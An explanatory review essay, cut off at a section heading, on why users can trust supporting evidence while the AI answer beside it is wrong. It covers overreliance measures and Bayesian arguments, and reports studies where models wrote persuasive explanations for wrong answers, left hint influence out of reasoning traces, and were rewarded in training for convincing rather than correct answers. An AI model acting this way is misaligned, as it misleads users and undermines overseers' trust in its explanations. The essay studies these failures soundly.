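# Trust in supporting evidence and trust in the AI answer: why users can rate one highly while the other is wrong

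## The answer, the evidence beside it, and how trust in each is measured

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude usually show supporting material with their answers, in the form of reasons, intermediate steps, quotations or links to web pages. A user judges both the material and the answer, and can be right about one and wrong about the other. Researchers in human-computer interaction study why people accept or reject what an AI system tells them, while researchers in natural language processing test whether the material backs the answer.

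A user can have good reason to trust the evidence beside an answer even when the answer is wrong. In an invented example, a parent asks an AI assistant whether a six-year-old with a fever may take a certain medicine. The assistant answers yes, at the standard dose, and quotes a national treatment guideline word for word: "The standard dose is one tablet every eight hours." The guideline is real, specialists wrote it, and the assistant's link leads to the quoted sentence. But the guideline's opening page limits it to adults, so the quotation doesn't support the answer, and that dose is dangerous for a six-year-old.

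### Four questions about one reply

*Is the quotation real?* In this example it is, but language models, the text-generating programs behind these assistants, can invent references. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) notes broken links and made-up titles and authors, especially from early systems that could not look documents up. Checking whether a quotation is real takes no medical knowledge, and software can do part of it. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) starts by testing whether each cited link opens.

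A source's reliability depends on the question as well as the publisher. A national guideline is reliable, at least for the patients it covers. *Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores each source on a grid of ten subject domains and six types of publication, so a personal blog can be acceptable for a cooking question but not for a medical one. *SourceBench* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) rates cited pages on eight measures, including freshness, objectivity and authority, and keeps these ratings separate from whether the answer is correct.

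The example fails because the quotation does not support the answer. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) sets out a widely used test, in which a passage *P* supports a statement *s* if an ordinary reader would affirm "According to P, s". The rater must first fill in whatever the statement leaves to context, so "Yes, at the standard dose" becomes "a six-year-old may take this medicine at the standard dose". Nobody who has seen the guideline's opening page would affirm that "according to this guideline". A rater who sees only the quoted sentence, and who reads the answer as a remark about the standard dose, might well accept it. Seo and colleagues built their scale for such cases, with five levels between full support and fabrication, because an answer can repeat a claim from a source but omit a critical qualifier. *From Ranked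 Documents to Reliable Contexts* (2026) describes a related fault, in which a document helps to produce an answer but concerns a time or situation that does not apply to the question.

*Is the answer true?* In the example it is false, but the quotation's failure to support it does not prove that. If a children's guideline elsewhere allowed the same dose, the answer would be true and the quotation would still not support it. If the quoted guideline had covered children but later turned out to be mistaken, the answer would have been fully supported but false. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately exclude truth from their test, taking the source as given and leaving its quality to other measures. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) separately checks whether a source entails or contradicts a piece of the response and whether each claim is correct and up to date.

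Labels such as "Fact Check" and "correct" can mislead in this literature because they refer to whether a source supports a claim, not whether the claim is true. Onweller and colleagues' "Fact Check" measure awards a point when the cited page supports the claim, so a false claim that accurately repeats a false page would earn the point. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* calls a citation "correct" when it represents the cited document accurately.

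### What users see beside an answer

The quotation in the example is one kind of supporting material. The most familiar kind is an explanation, a passage giving reasons why the answer is correct. Language models add explanations to most factual answers without being asked. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, use "explanation" in this everyday sense. They don't assume that the explanation is what researchers call faithful, meaning that it describes how the model reached its answer.

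Some newer models also produce a reasoning trace, a long stretch of intermediate text before the answer. Users seldom see all of it. According to Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show what appears to be a summary. Other explanations are written afterwards, by a model told to justify an answer that is already fixed. A two-sided explanation argues both for and against the answer.

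Palod and colleagues show all four of these for a single problem from an Indian engineering entrance exam, the integral of x² cos x / (1 + eˣ) from −π/2 to π/2, which equals π²/4 − 2. The trace is long and repetitive. At one point it reads "Is that property always valid?" and goes through the symmetry rule again. The summary includes the rule but not the doubt about it. The after-the-fact explanation is a clean textbook derivation, written by a different model from only the question and the answer. The two-sided version gives a similar derivation beside a list of possible slips, such as a sign error that would turn the −2 into +2. A reader who cannot do the integral gets four quite different impressions of how secure the same answer is.

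Sources also come in several forms. ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Copilot attach clickable links. Other tools show the evidence in the same window as the answer, and *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) gives Consensus AI and Gemini's "double-check" feature as examples. The difference matters in studies of behaviour because a link provides evidence only to users who open it, although everyone can see that it is there. *Trust Me on This* (2026) tests supporting passages, links that tie each statement to its source and, more unusually, a note of relevant aspects of the topic that the answer left out.

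### Trust, reliance and the object of a rating

The parent might rate the reply six out of seven for trust and still phone a pharmacist before doing anything. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022), a paper on explainable AI (XAI), uses Lee and See's distinction between trust and reliance. Trust is an attitude, which researchers measure with questionnaires, and reliance is behaviour that follows a system's advice, which they can observe directly. In *Explaining the Unexplainable* (2024), Sadeghi, Pöttgen and colleagues measure both perceived and demonstrated trust. Their participants made a prediction, saw the system's prediction, kept or changed their own, and at the end answered questions about trust.

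Trust as an attitude can differ from reliance as a behaviour in either direction. People may rely on a system they distrust because they have no alternative or, as Warren and colleagues point out, because they want to shed responsibility for the decision. Students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) trusted teaching staff more than AI but relied more on AI, partly for social reasons.

Reliance is not simple to measure either. The simplest measure is agreement, the share of cases in which the user's final answer matches the system's, but this also counts users who would have given that answer anyway. Most experimenters therefore ask users for a decision both before and after the advice. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments, 20 of which used this design or a longer version of it. Measured reliance also depends on the options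 users are given. Warren and colleagues first asked people whether a claim was true or false, but in pilot sessions people read the evidence and ignored the AI. The researchers then changed the choice to "Use AI Prediction" or "Do more research", the second of which people can choose without calling the prediction wrong.

A rating can be about the answer, the system or the supporting material, and Palod and colleagues asked about each separately. After each problem, participants said whether the AI's answer was correct (yes or no), how far they agreed with the statement "I trust the AI system's outputs", and whether the reasoning helped them understand how the model reached its answer. They also answered a question on confidence. Kim and colleagues likewise asked participants whether a response "offers good justification for its answer", and recorded separately whether they went along with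 the answer.

A single trust score does not separate these. The parent's six out of seven might reflect confidence that the quotation is genuine, respect for the guideline's authors, a good experience with the assistant last week, or a belief that the child may take the tablet. Researchers disagree about what the standard scales measure. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) treats a well-known scale of trusting beliefs and intentions as essentially a measure of "subjective reliance".

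Averaging trust ratings also hides whether users can tell right answers from wrong ones. Suppose one group rates every answer five, while another rates right answers seven and wrong ones three. If half the answers are right, both groups average five, though only the second can tell the difference.

### Overreliance, false trust and discrimination

Better measures start by sorting every decision into one of four cells, according to whether the answer was right or wrong and whether the user accepted or rejected it. The numbers below are invented. Three groups of users each judge 50 right and 50 wrong answers. One group sees only the answers, another also sees supporting material of type A, and the third sees the answers with material of type B.

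| What users see | Right, accepted | Right, rejected | Wrong, accepted | Wrong, rejected | Overreliance | False trust rate | Discrimination (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 20 | 30 | 15 | 35 | 30% | 43% | 0.27 |
| Answer with material A | 35 | 15 | 30 | 20 | 60% | 46% | 0.27 |
| Answer with material B | 40 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40% | 33% | 1.09 |

Overreliance is the share of wrong answers that users accept. For answers alone, it is 15 out of 50, or 30%. Palod and colleagues define the false trust rate as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Users accepted 35 answers, including the same 15 wrong ones, so the false trust rate is 43%.

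Material B raises overreliance but lowers the false trust rate. Users accept 20 wrong answers, up from 15 with the answer alone, so overreliance rises from 30% to 40%. They also accept twice as many right answers, so wrong answers make up a smaller share of those they accept, and the false trust rate falls from 43% to 33%. Depending on the measure they chose, people could accurately report that material B made things better or worse. The same pattern appears in real data, between two of the conditions that Palod and colleagues compared.

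Discrimination tells the two materials apart. It comes from signal detection theory, a method for separating how well people distinguish two kinds of thing from how readily they say yes. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, apply it to AI advice. Let *H* be the share of right answers that users accept and *F* the share of wrong ones, and let *z* convert a share into a position on the standard bell curve. Then

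$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)].$$

The first quantity, d′, measures discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, and is zero for someone who accepts both equally often. The second, *c*, measures the general tendency to accept or reject answers, with negative values meaning a leaning towards acceptance. With material A, *c* moves from 0.39 to −0.39 while d′ stays at 0.27, so users accept answers more readily but are no better at telling which are right. With material B, they also accept answers more readily, but d′ quadruples.

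Whether material B is an improvement still depends on the stakes. With it, users accept 20 more right answers but also 5 more wrong ones, which is worthwhile for pub-quiz questions but perhaps terrible for questions about children's medicines. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) defines over-reliance as a standard of acceptance that is too lenient for the stakes, and reflexive suspicion as one that is too strict. A user who rejects every answer has an over-reliance of zero but gets no use out of the system.

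The false trust rate also depends on how often the AI is right. If the material B group kept accepting 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, but used a system that is right 90 times in 100, they would accept 72 right answers and 4 wrong ones. Their false trust rate would drop to about 5%, while overreliance would stay at 40%. Kim and colleagues and Palod and colleagues both set the AI's accuracy at 50% to have enough errors to study, so a false trust rate from such an experiment does not apply to a more accurate product.

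The definition of "overreliance" also varies between studies, so it needs checking in each one. Raees and Papangelis list a formula that counts the correct first decisions that users changed to incorrect ones because of the AI's advice, then divides by the number of cases in which user and AI at first disagreed. If a parent already believed the child could take the medicine and accepted the assistant's wrong answer, the case counts as overreliance under the table's definition but not under this formula, because the parent and the assistant agreed from the start.

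### What the evidence has to settle

To test whether people rate supporting material higher when the answer is correct, researchers need ratings of material shown beside both right and wrong answers, and an independent record of which answers are right. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) extracts 57 features from each AI explanation, such as length and the use of quotations, and tests which predict a correct answer and which predict that people will choose the explanation. A feature that predicts people's choices but not correctness is a false signal.

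Testing whether the material makes people accept more wrong answers requires showing the same wrong answers to some users with the material and to others without it. High ratings can't replace this comparison, because parents might rate the guideline quotation just as highly under a wrong answer as under a right one, and still ring the pharmacist to check the answer.

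## Why convincing evidence can accompany a wrong answer

In the medicine example, the quotation was real and true, but it was about adults and so irrelevant to a six-year-old. An assistant can reach the same dangerous advice in at least four other ways and still show evidence that looks sound. The medical details are again invented.

The source may be unreliable. The assistant quotes a parenting blog: "Six-year-olds can safely take one tablet every eight hours." The quotation fully supports the answer, but the blogger is mistaken. Advertising can cause a similar problem. GopherCite, a DeepMind system that quotes web pages, answered that Red Bull gives you wings and quoted the company's slogan as evidence.

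An assistant can quote a source selectively. For example, it might quote "Children may take one tablet every eight hours" from a children's guideline but leave out the end of the sentence, "from the age of twelve".

*Invented evidence.* The assistant attributes to the national guideline a sentence about six-year-olds that the guideline does not contain.

One bad inference can make an answer wrong even when the facts and arithmetic behind it are correct. Suppose an assistant correctly reports that a 20-kilogram child may take at most 1,200 milligrams of a medicine a day and that each tablet contains 400 milligrams. Three tablets make 1,200 milligrams, so it concludes that one tablet every eight hours is safe. But the daily limit doesn't show how much the child can take at once, and 400 milligrams of this medicine is too much for a single dose.

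A parent who opens the link will see that the invented sentence isn't there and that the shortened one has a second half. Opening the link won't expose the problem with the blog, which does contain the quoted sentence, or the mistaken step from a daily limit to a single dose, which has no link to check.

Language models can produce convincing support for wrong answers on request. In *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful*, Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues (2024) told three commercial models to convince readers of wrong answers, then used GPT-4 Turbo to label the methods in each explanation. On common-sense questions, it labeled 67% to 79% of explanations as using selective evidence and 10% to 28% as containing logical fallacies. One question asked what the government sometimes has too much of. GPT-3.5 defended the wrong option, "trouble", by pointing out that governments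 face conflicts and challenges, which is true but doesn't make it the best of the five options. The researchers did not label explanations of right answers, but they expect the same methods to appear in them. If so, readers could not use these methods as signs of error.

### How far a convincing explanation should change a reader's mind

Suppose the assistant is right 80% of the time on questions like the parent's. Let *a* be the chance that it gives a convincing explanation when its answer is right, and *b* the chance that it gives one when its answer is wrong. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, then gives

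$$\frac{P(\text{right}\mid\text{convincing})}{P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{convincing})}=\frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})}\times\frac{a}{b}.$$

Suppose 80 of 100 answers are right, so the odds that an answer is right are 4 to 1 before the user reads the explanation. If 90% of right answers (*a* = 0.9) and 90% of wrong ones (*b* = 0.9) come with a convincing explanation, then 72 right answers and 18 wrong ones have one. The odds for an answer with a convincing explanation are still 4 to 1, or an 80% probability of being right. If *b* is only 0.45, 9 wrong answers have one, so the odds double to 8 to 1 and the probability rises to about 89%.

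| *a* | *b* | Chance the answer is right if the explanation convinces | Chance if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.89 | 0.42 |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.73 | 0.94 |

In the middle row, explanations are most useful when they fail to convince. A convincing explanation raises the chance that the answer is right by nine percentage points, while an unconvincing one cuts it by almost half. A reader who accepts an answer whenever its explanation is convincing will accept a share *a* of right answers and *b* of wrong ones. The reader's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, measured by d′, is then about 1.4 in the middle row and zero in the top row, however good the explanations seem.

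An explanation can help users tell right answers from wrong ones only if wrong answers are harder to explain convincingly. That difference disappears when a system fixes its answer first and can make a good case for anything. As the system becomes more skilful, the probability that it gives a convincing explanation approaches 1 for both right and wrong answers, so the ratio of the two probabilities also approaches 1.

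Sadeghi and colleagues built a simple system of this kind. It made random predictions, such as that a patient had a low risk of stroke. An algorithm then explained every prediction without making up facts about the patients. It looked for similar people in a health dataset. If at least 60% of them fitted the prediction, the explanation gave the percentage, which was 86.36% in one case. Otherwise, the algorithm listed features that would supposedly have changed the prediction.

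In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) tested how arguments affect ratings of right and wrong answers. They took 100 everyday questions from two datasets, each with a right answer and a wrong one, and had GPT-4o write an argument for every answer. Five people rated each answer's plausibility from 1 to 5. Compared with earlier ratings of the same answers without arguments, ratings of wrong answers rose by 0.47 points on one dataset and 0.45 on the other, while ratings of right answers fell by 0.26 and 0.44. The gap between right and wrong answers shrank from 1.76 points to 1.03 on the first dataset and from 1.94 to 1.05 on the second.

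The fall in ratings for right answers is odd. Palta and colleagues suggest that reading an argument for something obvious makes people wonder whether it is obvious. The new raters were not the people who gave the earlier ratings, and they may have avoided the ends of the scale, but that would not explain why arguments against wrong answers lowered ratings that were already low.

Ajwani and colleagues also asked people to rate how convincing wrong answers were before and after reading an explanation. The average rating rose from 2.96 to 3.53 out of 5 with GPT-4's explanations, but by only 0.06 and 0.10 with those of the other two models. Raters gave GPT-4's explanations 4.68 out of 5 for factual correctness, although all the explanations were for wrong answers. The researchers had chosen wrong answers that were only slightly worse than the right ones, so the high correctness rating may be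 partly deserved. They tested no right answers, so the study provides evidence only about *b*.

*b* can even exceed *a*, as in the table's bottom row. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) cites an experiment by Danry and colleagues in which explanations designed to mislead persuaded people more than accurate ones did. A misleading explanation can leave out the awkward facts that an honest one has to include.

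Both chances depend on the reader as well as the system. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) points out that technical terms in a medical explanation may impress a lay reader, while a doctor notices the flawed reasoning. The same text can have a high *b* for the parent and a low *b* for a pharmacist.

### Faithful explanations of wrong answers

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* distinguishes an explanation's faithfulness to how the model reached its answer from its plausibility, which is how convincing it seems to people. Many readers assume that an explanation is faithful.

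Herrewijnen and colleagues note that a faithful explanation can still support a wrong answer. If the assistant actually derived the single dose from the daily limit, an explanation that shows this step is faithful, but the dose is still too high.

A faithful explanation can still help a reader catch the error. A parent might spot the faulty step if the explanation includes it, but not if the model replaces it with a more plausible one. Unfaithful explanations can raise *b* this way.

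Researchers often test faithfulness by giving a model a multiple-choice question, then repeating it with a hint such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C". If the answer changes to C, they check whether the reasoning trace mentions the professor. Chen and colleagues (2025) ran this test on two models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's trace mentioned the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time. Traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so readers could not take a long trace as a sign that the hint had been disclosed.

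Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, extended the test to 12 open-weight models. Every hint pointed to a wrong option, and the models switched to that option 10,276 times. They acknowledged the hint in their reasoning traces in 69.7% of these cases, with individual models ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%. A different method of classifying the same traces gave 82.6%. For DeepSeek-R1, Young found a rate of 74.8%, almost twice the earlier result, and suggests more explicit hints, updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement as reasons for the difference.

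Users mostly read the final answer rather than the trace, and most final answers didn't mention the hints. In a rougher keyword search, Young found an acknowledgement of the hint in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Because all the hints were misleading, the final answers often left out information that would have warned the user.

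*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) disputes this way of measuring faithfulness. It argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, and that searching for words can mislead because a model may mention a hint that did not influence its reasoning. Young's figures are therefore better evidence about what users get to read than about how the models reached their answers.

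In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) recorded the internal activity of five small models just before they started to reason, and trained a simple detector to predict the final answer from it. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the detector scored between 0.81 and 1.00 on three of the four tasks, so the models had apparently settled on many answers before writing any reasons. On the fourth task, logical deduction, the detector scored between 0.69 and 0.88. Reasoning improved accuracy most on that task, so the models seem to have worked out more of the answer as they went.

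The same researchers then altered the models' internal activity to push them towards the opposite answer. The models often switched to the wrong answer and produced reasons for it. Sometimes the reasons were false, as when one model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In other cases the premises were true but the conclusion did not follow from them. The medicine example has the same two errors, invented evidence and a wrong inference, and here both appeared in models that wrote their reasons after settling on an answer. The experiment does not show how often this happens in normal use, because the researchers caused the errors themselves and used models far smaller than current commercial ones.

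There is also good evidence that explanations carry real information about a model. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, had a model answer a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explain its answer. A second model then predicted what the first would answer about a patient who differed in one or two details, once without seeing the explanation and once with it. Their score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

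$$\text{NSG}=\frac{\text{accuracy with explanation}-\text{accuracy without}}{1-\text{accuracy without}}.$$

If the second model's accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the gain is 9 of a possible 30 points, so the explanation scores 30%. The 18 models the researchers tested, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, scored between 11% and 37%. But between 5% and 15% of explanations were so misleading that all five predicting models got the next answer wrong. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

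Mayne and colleagues measure how well an explanation predicts the model's behaviour, not how well it predicts the truth. An explanation such as "This patient is too young for heart disease" might let an observer predict exactly how the model will judge the next young patient, yet still be poor medical reasoning.

### Explanations, photographs and empty reasons

Psychologists found long before language models that explaining a claim can make it seem more likely. In a 1977 experiment, Lee Ross and colleagues gave people a psychiatric patient's case history and asked them to explain a later event in the patient's life, such as suicide. Even after being told that the event was hypothetical, the participants rated it as more likely than did people who had not explained it.

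Koehler (1991) reviewed this and similar experiments in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* and argued that people must temporarily treat a claim as true to explain it, which affects how they see the remaining evidence. Researchers found the same effect with other topics, such as elections, and could weaken it by asking people to explain the opposite outcome as well. Most of these studies are old and used students. The effect could also be weaker for AI users, because they only read an explanation, while the participants had to think one up.

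In *Nonprobative Photographs (or Words) Inflate Truthiness*, Newman, Garry and colleagues (2012) tested how material that proves nothing affects belief. Participants saw the names of celebrities, some with a photograph of the person at work, and quickly judged whether a claim about each was true. One group judged "This famous person is alive" and another judged "This famous person is dead". When the names were unfamiliar, the photographs made people in both groups more likely to say "true". Because the photographs increased belief in opposite claims, they could not have helped anyone tell which was right. Short verbal descriptions had a similar effect.

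In 2015 the same research group reported several replications of the effect, which appeared when each person saw some claims with photographs and others without. It disappeared when one group saw photographs with every claim and another group saw none. If supporting material works the same way, it should raise belief most when only some answers have it, and less in a product that attaches links to every answer.

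Even a reason without content can persuade people. In a 1978 experiment by Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, someone asked people at a photocopier to let them go first. When the request was to copy five pages, 60% agreed if the person gave no reason, 94% if the person said they were in a rush, and 93% if the reason was "because I have to make copies". When it was twenty pages, 24% agreed with either the empty reason or no reason, and 42% agreed if the person said they were in a rush. A partial replication by Folkes in 1985 found that agreement depended on the reason given, which suggests that people were paying more attention than Langer and colleagues had thought.

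In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues tested empty explanations in a prototype that recommended food. Participants saw no explanation, an empty one or a real one. They trusted the prototype about as much with empty explanations as with real ones. The study had only 30 people in three groups, so it could easily have missed a difference.

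Larger experiments with bogus explanations, which sound plausible but have nothing to do with how the system works, have given mixed results. Sadeghi and colleagues asked 162 people to predict strokes, rain and water safety with the help of their random system. When the system disagreed with a participant's first prediction, the odds of switching to its prediction were 2.18 times as high with an explanation as without one. The confidence interval runs from 1.04 to 4.56, so the effect could be tiny or very large. The odds of a higher rating for "I trust the system" were 2.68 times as high with an explanation. The analysis of switching combines switches to right and wrong predictions, so it measures willingness to follow the system, not overreliance alone.

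In *My, my, how can I resist you?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2023), 80 participants judged whether old Eurovision songs had come first or last, then saw AI predictions that were right half the time. One group also saw explanations that ChatGPT had written around a randomly chosen line of the lyrics. When the AI disagreed with them, both groups switched to its answer in about 8% of cases. The group with explanations reported slightly higher trust, but the difference was not significant and only 31 people filled in the trust questionnaire. Most of those who commented on the explanations found them plausible but kept their own answers.

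The participants' confidence may account for much of the difference. In the stroke, rain and water tasks, people who were sure of their first prediction switched in about 10% of cases without an explanation and 14% with one. Among those who were not confident at all, the figures were 71% and 87%. The Eurovision participants mostly preferred their own intuition, so the explanations had little chance of changing their predictions.

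### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

All these experiments used material that people could not easily check. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets people verify the answer. Its example is a maze. If an AI says only that a way out exists, the user must either believe it or solve the maze. If the AI also draws the path, the user can check whether it crosses a wall.

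An AI's path through a maze has been compared to the certificate of a hard computational problem, a solution that takes a long time to find but little time to check. Checking the path can still leave the user unsure of the right answer. If the path goes through a wall, the AI has made a mistake, but there may be another way out. And if the question is which of three exits is closest, a path to one of them isn't enough, because the user needs to compare all three.

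Fok and Weld sorted 29 tasks from earlier experiments by whether the explanation allowed verification. In all five tasks where it did, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. Twenty-one of the other 24 tasks showed no such gain. The remaining three did, but people did just as well with the AI's recommendation and a confidence score. However, Fok and Weld already knew the results when they decided what counted as verifiable.

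One of their examples of a verifiable answer is Albert Einstein's birthplace. A passage from a trusted source saying he was born in Ulm settles the question. The guideline quotation in the medicine example appears to settle the dose in the same way, so a parent who did not know it was about adults could feel they had verified the dose.

Fok and Weld also think that faithfulness matters little for a single decision. If the assistant guessed the dose and then found a children's dosing table that confirmed it, the table would be useful even though it hadn't influenced the guess. Herrewijnen and colleagues disagree, arguing that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. Fok and Weld's view is more convincing for the parent's decision tonight, but a hospital deciding whether to use the assistant for the next thousand questions has more reason to care how it reaches its answers.

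An explanation that people can check helps only if they check it. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) treat checking as a choice in which people weigh the effort against what they gain by being right. They predicted that explanations would reduce overreliance when the task is hard and the explanation is easy to check, and that higher rewards would also reduce it. They suggest that earlier experiments often found no benefit because checking the explanation took about as much work as doing the task.

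In five studies, 731 people had to say which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI was right 80% of the time, and when it was wrong, the path it highlighted went through a wall. The highlighted path made no clear difference to how often people accepted wrong answers in small and medium mazes, but they accepted fewer in the largest mazes, which were 50 squares by 50. When the AI instead listed its path in words ("left, left, up, right"), people accepted wrong answers about as often as with no explanation. They also accepted fewer wrong answers when the bonus for each correct maze was 50 cents instead of one cent. In a small exploratory test, the researchers coloured the path blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 participants accepted a wrong answer.

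Explanations were especially likely to help people catch wrong answers in the mazes, because every wrong answer came with a visible error, participants needed no special knowledge to see it, and they had practised with feedback. A parent who is given a wrong dose backed by a blog has no such visible error to notice.

### What the two accounts predict

Checking matters in the probability argument because it lowers *b*. Let *b*₀ be the chance that the explanation of a wrong answer convinces someone who does not check it. If readers check a share *k* of explanations, and a check exposes the fault in a share *e* of the wrong ones, then

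$$b=b_0(1-ke),$$

assuming that readers check right and wrong answers equally often and that a check never turns them against a right one. With *b*₀ at 0.9, *ke* must reach 0.5 to bring *b* down to 0.45. In a maze *e* is close to 1, so readers need to check only half the time. If a check exposes only half the faults, because readers notice shortened quotations but miss bad sources and bad inferences, they have to check every explanation to get the same result.

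The psychological experiments suggest that *k* is often close to zero and that merely giving people a reason makes them more willing to believe. If so, explanations should make people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers, while leaving their ability to tell the two apart roughly unchanged. Empty or bogus explanations should persuade nearly as well as real ones, a longer explanation might persuade more even if it adds no evidence, and people who are least sure of their own answer should be swayed the most.

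In Vasconcelos and colleagues' account, *k* depends on effort and reward. The account predicts that people will accept fewer wrong answers when checking the explanation is much easier than doing the task, with little change when it is not. Putting the evidence next to the answer should then work better than putting it behind a link, and people should check more when a mistake would have consequences for them. But people who trust a source may see less reason to check it.

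The accounts differ most clearly over explanations that are hard to check. If the mere presence of a reason persuades people, these explanations should increase overreliance. If overreliance depends on the effort of checking, they should make no difference. The results from mazes with written paths fit the effort account, but Vasconcelos and colleagues had deliberately removed features that might build trust, and a list of turns is not persuasive prose. Sadeghi and colleagues' results fit the first account, in tasks where participants had no practical way to check the prediction. A fluent medical explanation is closer to those tasks than to a maze, at least for a parent who cannot judge the dose.

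## What happens when raters judge support and truth separately

Researchers can measure how often good evidence accompanies wrong answers by having people judge each answer twice, once for its support and once for its truth. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, did this with GopherCite, the DeepMind system that quoted Red Bull's slogan. GopherCite sent each question to Google Search, and a large language model wrote an answer from the results. The software prevented invented quotations by forcing each one to match its source word for word.

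Raters saw each answer beside its quotation. They marked the answer *plausible* if it would be a reasonable reply in a conversation, and *supported* if the quotation was "sufficient to convince you that the whole answer is true". They also had to mark an answer unsupported if they happened to know it was false, so this test includes some judgement of truth, unlike Rashkin and colleagues' test of support. On 115 ordinary factual questions, raters found 80% of the best version's answers both plausible and supported, close to the 83.5% for answers and passages chosen by human annotators.

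The researchers then used TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw false answers. Raters judged support and plausibility as before. In a separate task, raters judged whether the same answers were literally true of the real world. For this task they saw the test's lists of correct and incorrect answers instead of the quotations. Raters judged 59.3% of the answers supported and plausible, but only 22.4% truthful.

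Of all the answers, 59.3% were supported and plausible, but only 22.4% were truthful. Even if every truthful answer was also supported and plausible, at least 36.9% of all answers were supported and plausible but untrue. If a reader had accepted every supported and plausible answer, at least 62% of the answers they trusted would have been untrue.

Gopher, the underlying model, answered without quotations and was truthful more often (31.0%), but many of its truthful answers were uninformative. The share of answers that were both truthful and informative was almost the same for Gopher (21.2%) and GopherCite (22.2%), which always had to give a direct answer.

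Another TruthfulQA question was about what firemen do to houses containing controversial books. GopherCite answered "burn them" and quoted a description of *Fahrenheit 451*, a novel about a fireman whose job is to burn outlawed books and the houses they are hidden in. Raters marked this answer plausible and supported, as they did the answer about Red Bull's wings. Both quotations were genuine, but they described a novel and a slogan, while the questions were about the real world.

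Menick and colleagues give two reasons for such cases. First, the examples they used to train GopherCite didn't cover slogans, satire or fiction. Raters' comments suggest that they knew the answers weren't literally true, so a "supported" rating doesn't mean the rater believed that Red Bull gives people wings. Second, GopherCite had to quote something, and few web pages say that Red Bull does not make people grow wings, while many mention the slogan. When there was a debunking article to quote, as with the myth that people use only 10% of their brains, GopherCite quoted it and gave the right answer.

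The 36.9% figure is a poor guide to performance on everyday questions, because TruthfulQA's questions were written to elicit false answers. The two sets of ratings also relied on different information, since only the truth raters saw reference answers. Because the truth raters did not see the quotations, the study can't show whether a quotation makes a false answer more believable.

### How training can reward convincing support

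Menick and colleagues also used ratings to train GopherCite. Their method, now usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), is common in the development of AI assistants. It has three steps:

1. Raters see two answers to the same question, each with its quotation, and choose the one they prefer. The researchers collected 33,242 of these pairs.
2. A second model, called the reward model, learns to predict the raters' choices and gives each new answer a score.
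3. Training adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Alternatively, the system writes several answers and shows the one with the highest score. Each of GopherCite's TruthfulQA answers was the highest-scoring of 16.

A false answer can win at every step if its support looks good enough. GopherCite's reward model was given the quotation but not the rest of the document, because the researchers wanted it to have the same information as the raters. For the medicine question, it would have been given the quoted dose but not the guideline's opening page. An honest answer that the guideline doesn't cover six-year-olds might well have lost to the false one.

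The probabilities *a* and *b*, the chances that a right and a wrong answer come with a convincing explanation, show what this kind of training rewards. Suppose raters approve an answer whenever its explanation convinces them, and let *p* be the share of answers that are right. The share they approve is

$$R = pa + (1-p)b.$$

Suppose a model is right half the time (*p* = 0.5), and raters approve 90% of its right answers (*a* = 0.9) and 45% of its wrong ones (*b* = 0.45). Raters then approve 67.5% of all answers. Training could raise this to 72% either by making the model right 60% of the time or by leaving accuracy unchanged and making wrong answers convincing 54% of the time. The reward is the same either way. Each extra percentage point of accuracy adds *a* − *b* points of approval, so improving accuracy raises approval less as wrong answers become more convincing, and not at all once *b*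 equals *a*.

### Wrong answers that became more convincing

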